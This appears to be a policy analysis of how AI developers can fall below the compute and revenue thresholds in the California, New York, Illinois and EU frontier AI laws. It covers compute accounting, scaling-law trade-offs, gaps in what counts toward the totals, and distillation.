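# How AI developers can fall outside compute, revenue and entity thresholds in frontier AI laws

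## Whom do frontier AI laws cover, and what do their thresholds measure?

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states have passed one: California (SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The European Union has comparable rules within its much broader AI Act. Each law's main numerical threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model. The state laws add a threshold for the company's yearly revenue and reserve their heavier duties for developers above both.

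A company that wants to do business in a state but stay outside its law must therefore keep one or two numbers below the law's thresholds. How hard that is depends on what the law counts toward those numbers.

### Training compute

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer gives the model an enormous amount of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Most of a model's general ability comes from this stage.

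After pre-training, developers refine the model with further training. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

All of this is arithmetic, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A standard estimate for pre-training is

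C = 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then P is that fraction.)

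Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 but 10% below the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which exceeds the state threshold too.

The formula does not cover the operations a model uses during reinforcement learning to generate the attempts it then learns from. The state definitions include computing for reinforcement learning but prescribe no method of estimating it. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two methods, one that starts from the hardware and one that starts from the model's architecture.

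### Why legislators count compute and revenue

Legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable and because developers can estimate it before training begins. A large training run needs chips and money set aside months ahead, which gives the developer a basis for the estimate. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a finished model and a competent tester. The European Commission adds that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number that providers can calculate fairly easily. It also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, and leaves open the possibility of changing its approach.

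A high compute threshold spares most small firms, since few of them can pay for such a run. This protection will probably weaken as runs of that size get cheaper, and smaller companies will then rely more on the revenue test to stay out of the heavier duties. An analysis on Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' articles, put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful" and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

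Revenue is a much weaker sign of danger than compute, and mostly indicates whether a developer can afford a compliance department. New York first based its threshold on a developer's compute spending, which had to exceed $5 million on a single frontier model and $100 million in all. In 2026 the legislature replaced this test with one based on revenue, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and in the same amendments deleted a clause that had covered models distilled from frontier models.

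During the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, critics argued that a compute threshold nobody could update would come to catch routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies that pose little risk will complain if the law burdens them, but a developer won't complain if the law misses its capable model, and it can deliberately bring that about. Legislators are aware of this gap. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly contains a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

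### The tests in the four laws

The three state laws share one template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and their core definitions are nearly identical. The California text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "foundation model" as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

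A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it.

The New York State Senate's (2026) bill amending the RAISE Act has the same definitions as California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats them nearly word for word. Both also define "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, a phrase missing from California's list of definitions.

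The EU test has two compute thresholds and no revenue threshold. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, counts as a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission chose this figure because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data; by the formula above, such a model reaches it after about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech is out of scope even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is covered even below 10^23. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

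The table lists the tests and what applies once each is met. It is based on the statutory texts and the Commission's guidelines. For California's duties, it also draws on Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart the Future of Privacy Forum published before New York amended its law.

| Law and tier | What is measured | Whose figures are added together | Duties that begin here |
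|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California), frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations for one foundation model | The original run plus the developer's later training and material modifications | Transparency report at release; critical safety incident reports within 15 days; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection |
| **SB 53**, large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million gross revenue in the preceding calendar year | The developer and its affiliates | Published safety framework, which the developer must follow; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use; anonymous channel for employees |
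| **RAISE Act** (New York, as amended), frontier developer | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53; "person" includes a group acting in concert | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| **RAISE Act**, large frontier developer | As in SB 53 | The developer and its affiliates | Framework, summaries and internal-use reports as in California; disclosure statement naming major owners, renewed at least every two years; a share of the regulator's costs |
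| **SB 315** (Illinois), frontier developer | As in SB 53 | As in New York | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection |
| **SB 315**, large frontier developer | As in SB 53 | The developer and its affiliates | Yearly disclosure statement and fee; internal-use reports; anonymous channel for employees; from 2028, a published framework and a yearly independent audit |
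| **EU AI Act**, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and output in language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Training of one model by the provider or on its behalf | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content (lighter for some open-source models) |
| **EU AI Act**, model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP in total (presumption) | As above, over the model's whole life | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity |

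In all three states, the deadline for reporting an incident drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The state laws use compute to determine whether a developer is covered at all, and revenue to determine how extensive its duties are. The developer of the 9 × 10^25 model above would have no duties under any of the three laws, even with $50 billion in revenue. It would have the full set of systemic-risk duties in Europe if it placed the same model on the market there.

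A developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short factual report about the model, covering matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses, and must report serious incidents. It does not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. In New York and Illinois, it may also avoid civil penalties for breaking most of the rules that do apply to it. Those penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply when a *large* frontier developer fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its framework, and neither law's text extends them to smaller frontier developers.

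The laws also count compute separately for each model, so a developer that trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each is not a frontier developer. When one large model brings a company under the law, the duties apply to that model and not to those below the threshold. For example, SB 315 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. A company can therefore stay outside the law entirely, or be covered but keep a particular product outside it.

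The laws differ slightly in how they word their coverage of unfinished training runs. California and New York cover a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a developer there becomes a frontier developer once it starts a run that it plans to take past 10^26. Illinois's definition omits the words about intention. It still covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but it is less clear whether that includes a developer whose run has not yet passed the threshold and may stop short of it.

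A company is not covered just because it uses someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists firms that only use, host, license or build applications on others' models as outside the New York law's definition of a covered developer. Coverage is less certain for companies that retrain or materially modify a frontier model, and Cooley advises them to check. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

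Moving its head office would do little to take a developer outside these laws. The RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and the EU rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. SB 53 does not state a territorial limit, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume state law does not apply outside the state.

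### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to an analysis on Mondaq. SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's guidelines on these duties are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

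No federal statute has displaced the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law impliedly preempts some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation on 2 December 2026.

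The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would as introduced stop states from adding their own substantive duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change this to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive; the full text was not yet out at the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what the new Congress will do about AI. The outcome may matter less than it seems for a developer concerned with thresholds, because the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models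 above 10^26 operations and so would carry the same compute line into federal law.

### Avoidance, evasion and the burden of proof

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, while evasion means breaking the rule or misreporting the facts. A developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, completes it and stops has avoided the state laws. This is true even if the threshold was its only reason for stopping, because motive is not part of the state definitions. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations but reports 9 × 10^25 is a frontier developer in breach of its duties.

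A developer whose true compute total is close to 10^26 operations might choose the estimation method that yields the lowest figure, or leave out stages that it considers experimental. Whether that is avoidance or evasion depends on how a court reads the law's wording on what counts toward the total, and no state has yet published detailed counting rules like those in the Commission's annex.

In New York and Illinois, the attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover the penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million. The regulator can act by itself when a large frontier developer lacks a current disclosure statement or has put false information in it, and may impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Neither law shifts the burden of proof, so under the ordinary rule the authority that brings the case has to prove that the company is covered. It would have to show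 how many operations a private company performed, in its own data centres or on rented machines, and how much revenue the company had. Both states will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company that believes it is below the threshold files nothing, and neither law requires it to explain why.

EU rules require more of the developer. A provider must estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below, it should keep monitoring compute use for the rest of the model's life. A provider that passes the threshold and fails to notify the Commission risks a fine.

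The provider can then contest the classification, but it must produce the evidence. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut this presumption with benchmark results, forecasts of such results, or details of the model's architecture and data. It cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigations still poses the risks that they mitigate. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

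The Commission's standard for "most advanced" can change over time, and it considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 therefore has a better chance of being exempted than one at 9 × 10^25, and its chance should improve as the leading models pull further ahead. The state laws have no such procedure, and they apply the 10^26 threshold regardless of how dangerous a model is.

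Below 10^25 the presumption does not apply, but the legal test is still capability. A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models counts as a model with systemic risk whatever its compute, and the Commission can also designate one by decision. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, however, only compute triggers the duty to notify, through either the 10^25 total or a separate threshold for companies that modify an existing high-impact model. A provider that reaches frontier capability below these thresholds is formally bound by the systemic-risk duties but does not have to notify the Commission about the model.

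## Can a developer train just below the compute threshold, and what does it give up?

A developer can keep a model below the state threshold of 10^26 operations by making it smaller or training it on less text. For example, by the formula C = 6 × P × D, a model with 400 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token) requires 2.4 × 10^12 operations per training token, so it reaches 10^26 after about 41.7 trillion tokens. If the developer stops at 40 trillion, the total is 9.6 × 10^25, and the model does not make the developer subject to any of the three state laws.

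### What a smaller run costs

Scaling laws give a rough idea of how much quality the developer loses. Researchers fit these formulas to many training runs to relate a model's compute to its test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. Lower is better. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use an exponent of 0.15, which they take from the *Chinchilla* paper by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a study of how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. If a developer cuts a run from C₁ operations to C₂, then

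new loss ÷ old loss = (C₁ ÷ C₂)^0.15

For the run that stops at 40 trillion tokens, the ratio is (1 ÷ 0.96)^0.15 = 1.006, a rise of 0.6%. Pistillo and Villalobos put the standard deviation of the loss in the Chinchilla data at around 1%, so a difference this small would be hard to detect even in a careful test. If a developer had planned a run of 5 × 10^26 and cut it to 10^26, the ratio would be 5^0.15 = 1.27, a rise of 27%. A developer therefore gives up very little by staying below the threshold if it had planned to finish close to it, and much more if it had planned to go far past it.

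The 27% applies to only part of the loss. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted includes a floor that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable, and the exponent of about 0.15 describes only the loss above that floor. For a model this large, the floor makes up most of the loss, and by their fit the total would rise by 1% to 2%. That is still a serious sacrifice, since developers pay for fivefold increases in compute to get reductions of about that size. But the percentages are better for comparing one cut with another than for predicting how much worse a product would be.

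Stopping at 40 trillion tokens leaves almost no room for later training, which also counts toward the threshold. Our developer has 4 × 10^24 operations left for all its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, about 4% of what it used for pre-training. If it wants to keep a fifth of the threshold free for reinforcement learning, it has to end pre-training at 8 × 10^25 operations, or 33.3 trillion tokens. By the same formula, stopping there raises the loss before reinforcement learning by 3.4% compared with a run that goes right up to the threshold.

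The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so it is harder to stay under. The developer that planned 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut its run to a fiftieth of that size, which would raise its loss by about 80% according to the formula. A company that wants to sell a leading model in Europe can't plausibly do that. If the smaller model somehow matched the leading ones, the AI Act's capability test would still apply to it.

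### Better algorithms under a fixed threshold

What a developer gives up by training below the threshold changes over time, because better architectures, data and training methods allow the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, performance that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 after 2.3 halvings, or about 19 months.

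The table applies both formulas to runs of different sizes. The last column gives the wait at a halving time of eight months, with the ends of the confidence interval in brackets.

| Planned run (operations) | Cut needed to come down to 10^26 | Rise in loss, with exponent 0.15 | Wait until better algorithms make up for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 × 10^26 | 4% | 0.6% | 2 weeks (1 to 4 weeks) |
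| 1.5 × 10^26 | 33% | 6% | 5 months (3 to 8) |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 11% | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| 5 × 10^26 | 80% | 27% | 19 months (12 to 33) |
| 10^27 | 90% | 41% | 27 months (17 to 47) |

The halving time is more uncertain than the bracketed range suggests. The data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gain to the adoption of the transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models now use, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If this is right, a steady halving time describes past progress poorly and is an unreliable basis for forecasts.

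Whatever the rate of progress, how much it helps a developer stay below the threshold depends on the developer's goal. Each year of progress makes it easier to build a model good enough for a particular product without crossing the threshold. Progress helps much less if the developer wants to match rivals, because a rival that trains with 5 × 10^26 operations has access to many of the same methods and keeps its lead. Staying below a fixed threshold therefore probably doesn't become much more attractive to companies at the frontier. Regulators should worry instead that the best model a company can build without being covered improves every year.

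The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvement as a reason to do so. The political pressure, however, has been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within months. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold among the amendments that took effect in July.

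A compute threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as the leading developers use more compute, while one meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. Raising the EU threshold would serve the first aim but let developers use more compute without crossing it.

### What goes into the total

The compute total so far has been based only on parameters and tokens. Developers also use compute for generating data, testing, failed attempts and helper models, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to leave as much of this out of the total as it can.

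Neither California's law nor New York's specifies whether compute used to generate training data counts toward the threshold. In the New York State Senate's text, the total "shall include" the original run and later training, so one could argue that it includes other things too. A developer would reply that computing "for the original training run" means only the run itself.

The question matters because developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 operations, and training a model of the same size on the trillion tokens kept takes 2.4 × 10^24. On the developer's reading of the state laws, the total excludes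 the generation step, which is more than three quarters of the computation.

The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, say that a provider should count toward the 10^25 threshold all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. A provider that merges the parameters of existing models, or starts from existing parameters, adds the compute that went into those. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic makes training cheaper but does not lower the count.

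The Commission lets providers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), if they don't improve the model;
- exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the provider throws away;
- auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning;
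- repeating calculations during training to save memory;
- training the parent model used in distillation.

Most of these exclusions are sensible if the aim is to measure the finished model, but the one for public data looks easy to exploit. It does not distinguish data that a provider found online from data it generated and published itself. A company could release a large synthetic data set, train on it, and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Releasing the data would also give it to competitors, which is a deterrent, but a weaker one for a company that already releases its models openly.

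#### The 30% margin

A provider may use any estimation method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A reported 9 × 10^24 is therefore acceptable if the true total is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, a range that extends above the 10^25 threshold. The true total could also be above the threshold for any other reported figure from about 7.7 × 10^24 up to 10^25.

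Some margin is unavoidable, because the provider has to make its first estimate before training begins. Even after a run ends, its compute can be hard to measure exactly. The Commission's hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the average share of peak speed they reach. If 25,000 chips run for 100 days at a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second (the speed the Commission uses for one common chip), the total is 9.6 × 10^25 operations at 45% utilisation and 1.07 × 10^26 at 50%. That difference would determine whether a state law covers the developer.

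The 30% margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The guidelines require the provider to use its best judgement and to record its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that believes its total is 1.17 × 10^25 and reports 9 × 10^24 is misreporting, even though the error is within 30%. The margin protects a provider that chooses the lower of two defensible estimates, and a regulator will struggle to prove which one the provider believed. The state laws specify no margin, so under them the question would be what the true total was.

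These rules appear to still be in force as first published. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, according to the web page that carries the official text. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold and open-source exemption, so these dates are more likely mistakes than signs of a revision.

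### How much should a developer have to count?

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much wider count. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and money that a developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out what went into open resources that already existed and that the developer got for free.
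3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor could check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

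Casper and colleagues compare these guidelines with two earlier sets, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and one that the Commission had published in draft. All three accept reasonable estimates, and the Forum also leaves out open resources. The Forum's count omits the training of a teacher model, which Casper and colleagues consider its most serious gap. They also object to earlier recommendations to count only end-to-end training, or to leave out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project, because a developer could then hide a substantial part of its work.

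The next table compares their proposal with the rules now in force.

| Does this compute count? | State laws | EU guidelines (10^25 threshold) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from purely risk-reducing work |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Public synthetic data | Not stated | No | No, unless the developer itself released it recently |
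| Evaluations | Not stated | No, if purely diagnostic | No, if they serve only to reduce risks to society |
| Fine-tuning done only to reduce risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failed experiments and abandoned branches | Not stated | No, if only people learn from them | Yes, though basic research is a grey area |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Not stated | No | Yes |

Their rule on public data would close the gap in the Commission's exclusion, which could let a developer publish a half-finished model and restart its compute count from zero. They suggest that a regulator could still count a resource if the developer released it within, say, six months before starting work on the new model.

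Under the state laws, a developer at 9.9 × 10^25 operations must count any further training that teaches its model to refuse criminal requests, so it could become covered because it made the model safer. Safety training usually takes little compute, so this will seldom matter. Exempting it would remove the perverse incentive, but developers could then label ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would make the developer justify each exemption in its report.

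The paper's sixth principle addresses a developer's ability to trade cost against compute. Paying people to write training data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if it both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so a developer could have avoided coverage by keeping either number down. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the developer would have to keep both down. The current state laws have no cost test for models, so the compute total is the only test left for developers with little revenue.

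Companies have a practical case for a narrower count, particularly for synthetic data. A developer's teams may generate data for several models at once, reuse some of it years later and discard most of it, so someone would have to decide how much of the compute to count toward each model. If the developer buys outputs from another company's model, it usually won't know how many operations that company used. Casper and colleagues concede that detailed reports would also add to the regulatory burden and give regulators sensitive information.

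I don't think these difficulties justify leaving synthetic data out of the compute count altogether, at least when the developer generates it in-house. The developer knows the size of the generating model and can log the number of tokens, and multiplying the two gives a compute estimate well within a 30% margin. The case for leaving synthetic data out is stronger for purchased data, where the price may be the only clue to the compute used, and for old data that several projects share.

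### Fine-tuning and enlarging an existing model

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the main American threshold was in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer might have trained a model to just below it, then continued training and called it fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have left a similar gap, because it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. The current state laws and the EU guidelines have closed this gap for developers that continue training their own models.

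Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one stage or several added together. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of pre-training compute, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They based the 15% figure on a 2% fall in loss, about two standard deviations, which they took as the smallest improvement that one could confidently detect. By the scaling formula, a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up.

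This number is doubtful, partly because it assumes that training can remove all of the loss. Once the irreducible part is included, 14.4% more compute lowers the total loss by well under 1%. Much of what fine-tuning does also doesn't show up in the loss. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of fine-tuned models that made large gains on particular tasks with less than 10% extra compute, and they cite a training method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% extra. Their estimate of how much compute fine-tuning usually takes also predates the large reinforcement-learning runs that developers now use to improve reasoning.

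A 15% allowance for fine-tuning would weaken a state law, because a developer could pre-train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, add almost 15% more in fine-tuning, and stay outside the law at a true total of about 1.14 × 10^26. The burden on small firms that modify other people's models is a real concern, but the laws could address it without giving the original developer an allowance.

A developer can also save compute through model expansion, which means adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the enlarged model. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Based on experiments published between 2022 and 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. In one comparison, the enlarged models needed about half the compute to match ordinary ones, and training the small starting model had used only 1% of the total.

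Adding up the compute of both stages, as EU providers must, does not remove this advantage. With a 50% saving, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match the performance of a 2 × 10^26 run, and with a 76% saving it could match a run of about 4.2 × 10^26. But many of the experiments used image models or small language models such as BERT and GPT-2, and it is unclear whether the savings would hold at a scale thousands of times larger. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. On the present evidence I would be reluctant to write either number into a statute, because a developer whose expansion saved only 20% would be covered at half the usual threshold or less.

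### Moving computation from training to use

A developer can also train a weaker model and use more compute on each request. None of these laws counts the compute used for inference (running a finished model) when customers use the model. The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model produce many answers and select the best one. Another is to have it write out long intermediate steps before it answers, as reasoning models do.

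Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times as much inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. In one mathematics test, ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as five times as much training. A developer that cut its training run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations might therefore recover the lost performance on such problems by having the model try each one ten times.

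The developer would then pay roughly ten times as much for every request. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this expense might keep developers from using inference to get around a threshold, and for a service with millions of casual users it probably would. It is much less of an obstacle for a small number of valuable tasks, such as searching for flaws in software, where a regulator might also be most concerned about the model's abilities. Their figures come largely from work on repeated sampling that predates reasoning models. Developers have since made long reasoning an ordinary feature of their products, so the old estimates are a weak guide to how much extra inference is now needed to make up for less training.

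Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length, and that training counts toward the threshold. If a model needs this training to make good use of extra compute at inference, then relying on inference reduces the counted compute by less than it appears to.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose to convert any inference above the normal level into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. This conversion is easy to get wrong. Their own example describes a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per request as three orders of magnitude, when it is four. The conversion rate also differs between tasks, so the same model could be above the threshold for coding and below it for translation. The amount of inference also depends on how the model is used, so a customer who raises the number of attempts from ten to a thousand would change the model's total after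 the developer had finished training it.

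## Can a developer escape by distilling from a larger model?

A developer can also keep its compute total low through distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The student picks up skills that the teacher needed far more compute to acquire, and both the state laws and the EU rules generally leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total.

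### How distillation works

In its current sense, distillation means prompting one model to produce text that then serves as training data for another, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer usually proceeds as follows:

1. It collects prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and ordinary questions.
2. It runs the teacher on them and saves the answers, often with the intermediate reasoning.
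3. It discards bad answers, for example by checking the mathematics or running the code.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers token by token, just as in any other training on text.

In an older variant, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. This gives the student more information per token, but the developer needs those probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model rarely provide them in full.

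The student needs little compute to learn because the teacher has already done the searching. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning may try a problem hundreds of times before it finds a good method, while the student trains only on the method that worked. The formula for the student's own compute, C = 6 × P × D, does not include the compute used to produce its training tokens.

### How much capability the student gets

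DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published one of the clearest tests of distillation in its paper on the reasoning model R1 (Guo and colleagues, 2025). It used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several smaller open models on them. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. The compute figures are estimates, calculated with the formula above from published model sizes and token counts.

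| Model | Pre-training compute | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 9 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 2 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-parameter model, the model gained much less and reached only 47.0% on AIME, though a longer run might have narrowed that gap. But this student had used about as much pre-training compute as the teacher. R1 has many more parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them per token. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasoning skills can be transferred with little compute between models of similar pre-training compute,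 but weaker evidence that a student can make up for a large difference in compute. The student with about a twentieth of the teacher's compute lost most of the teacher's mathematical ability, and its score on the science questions was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) studied how best to divide compute between teacher and student. It found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when the teacher already exists or will be used to train many students. A developer that has to train a teacher for just one student generally does better to spend the compute on training the student directly.

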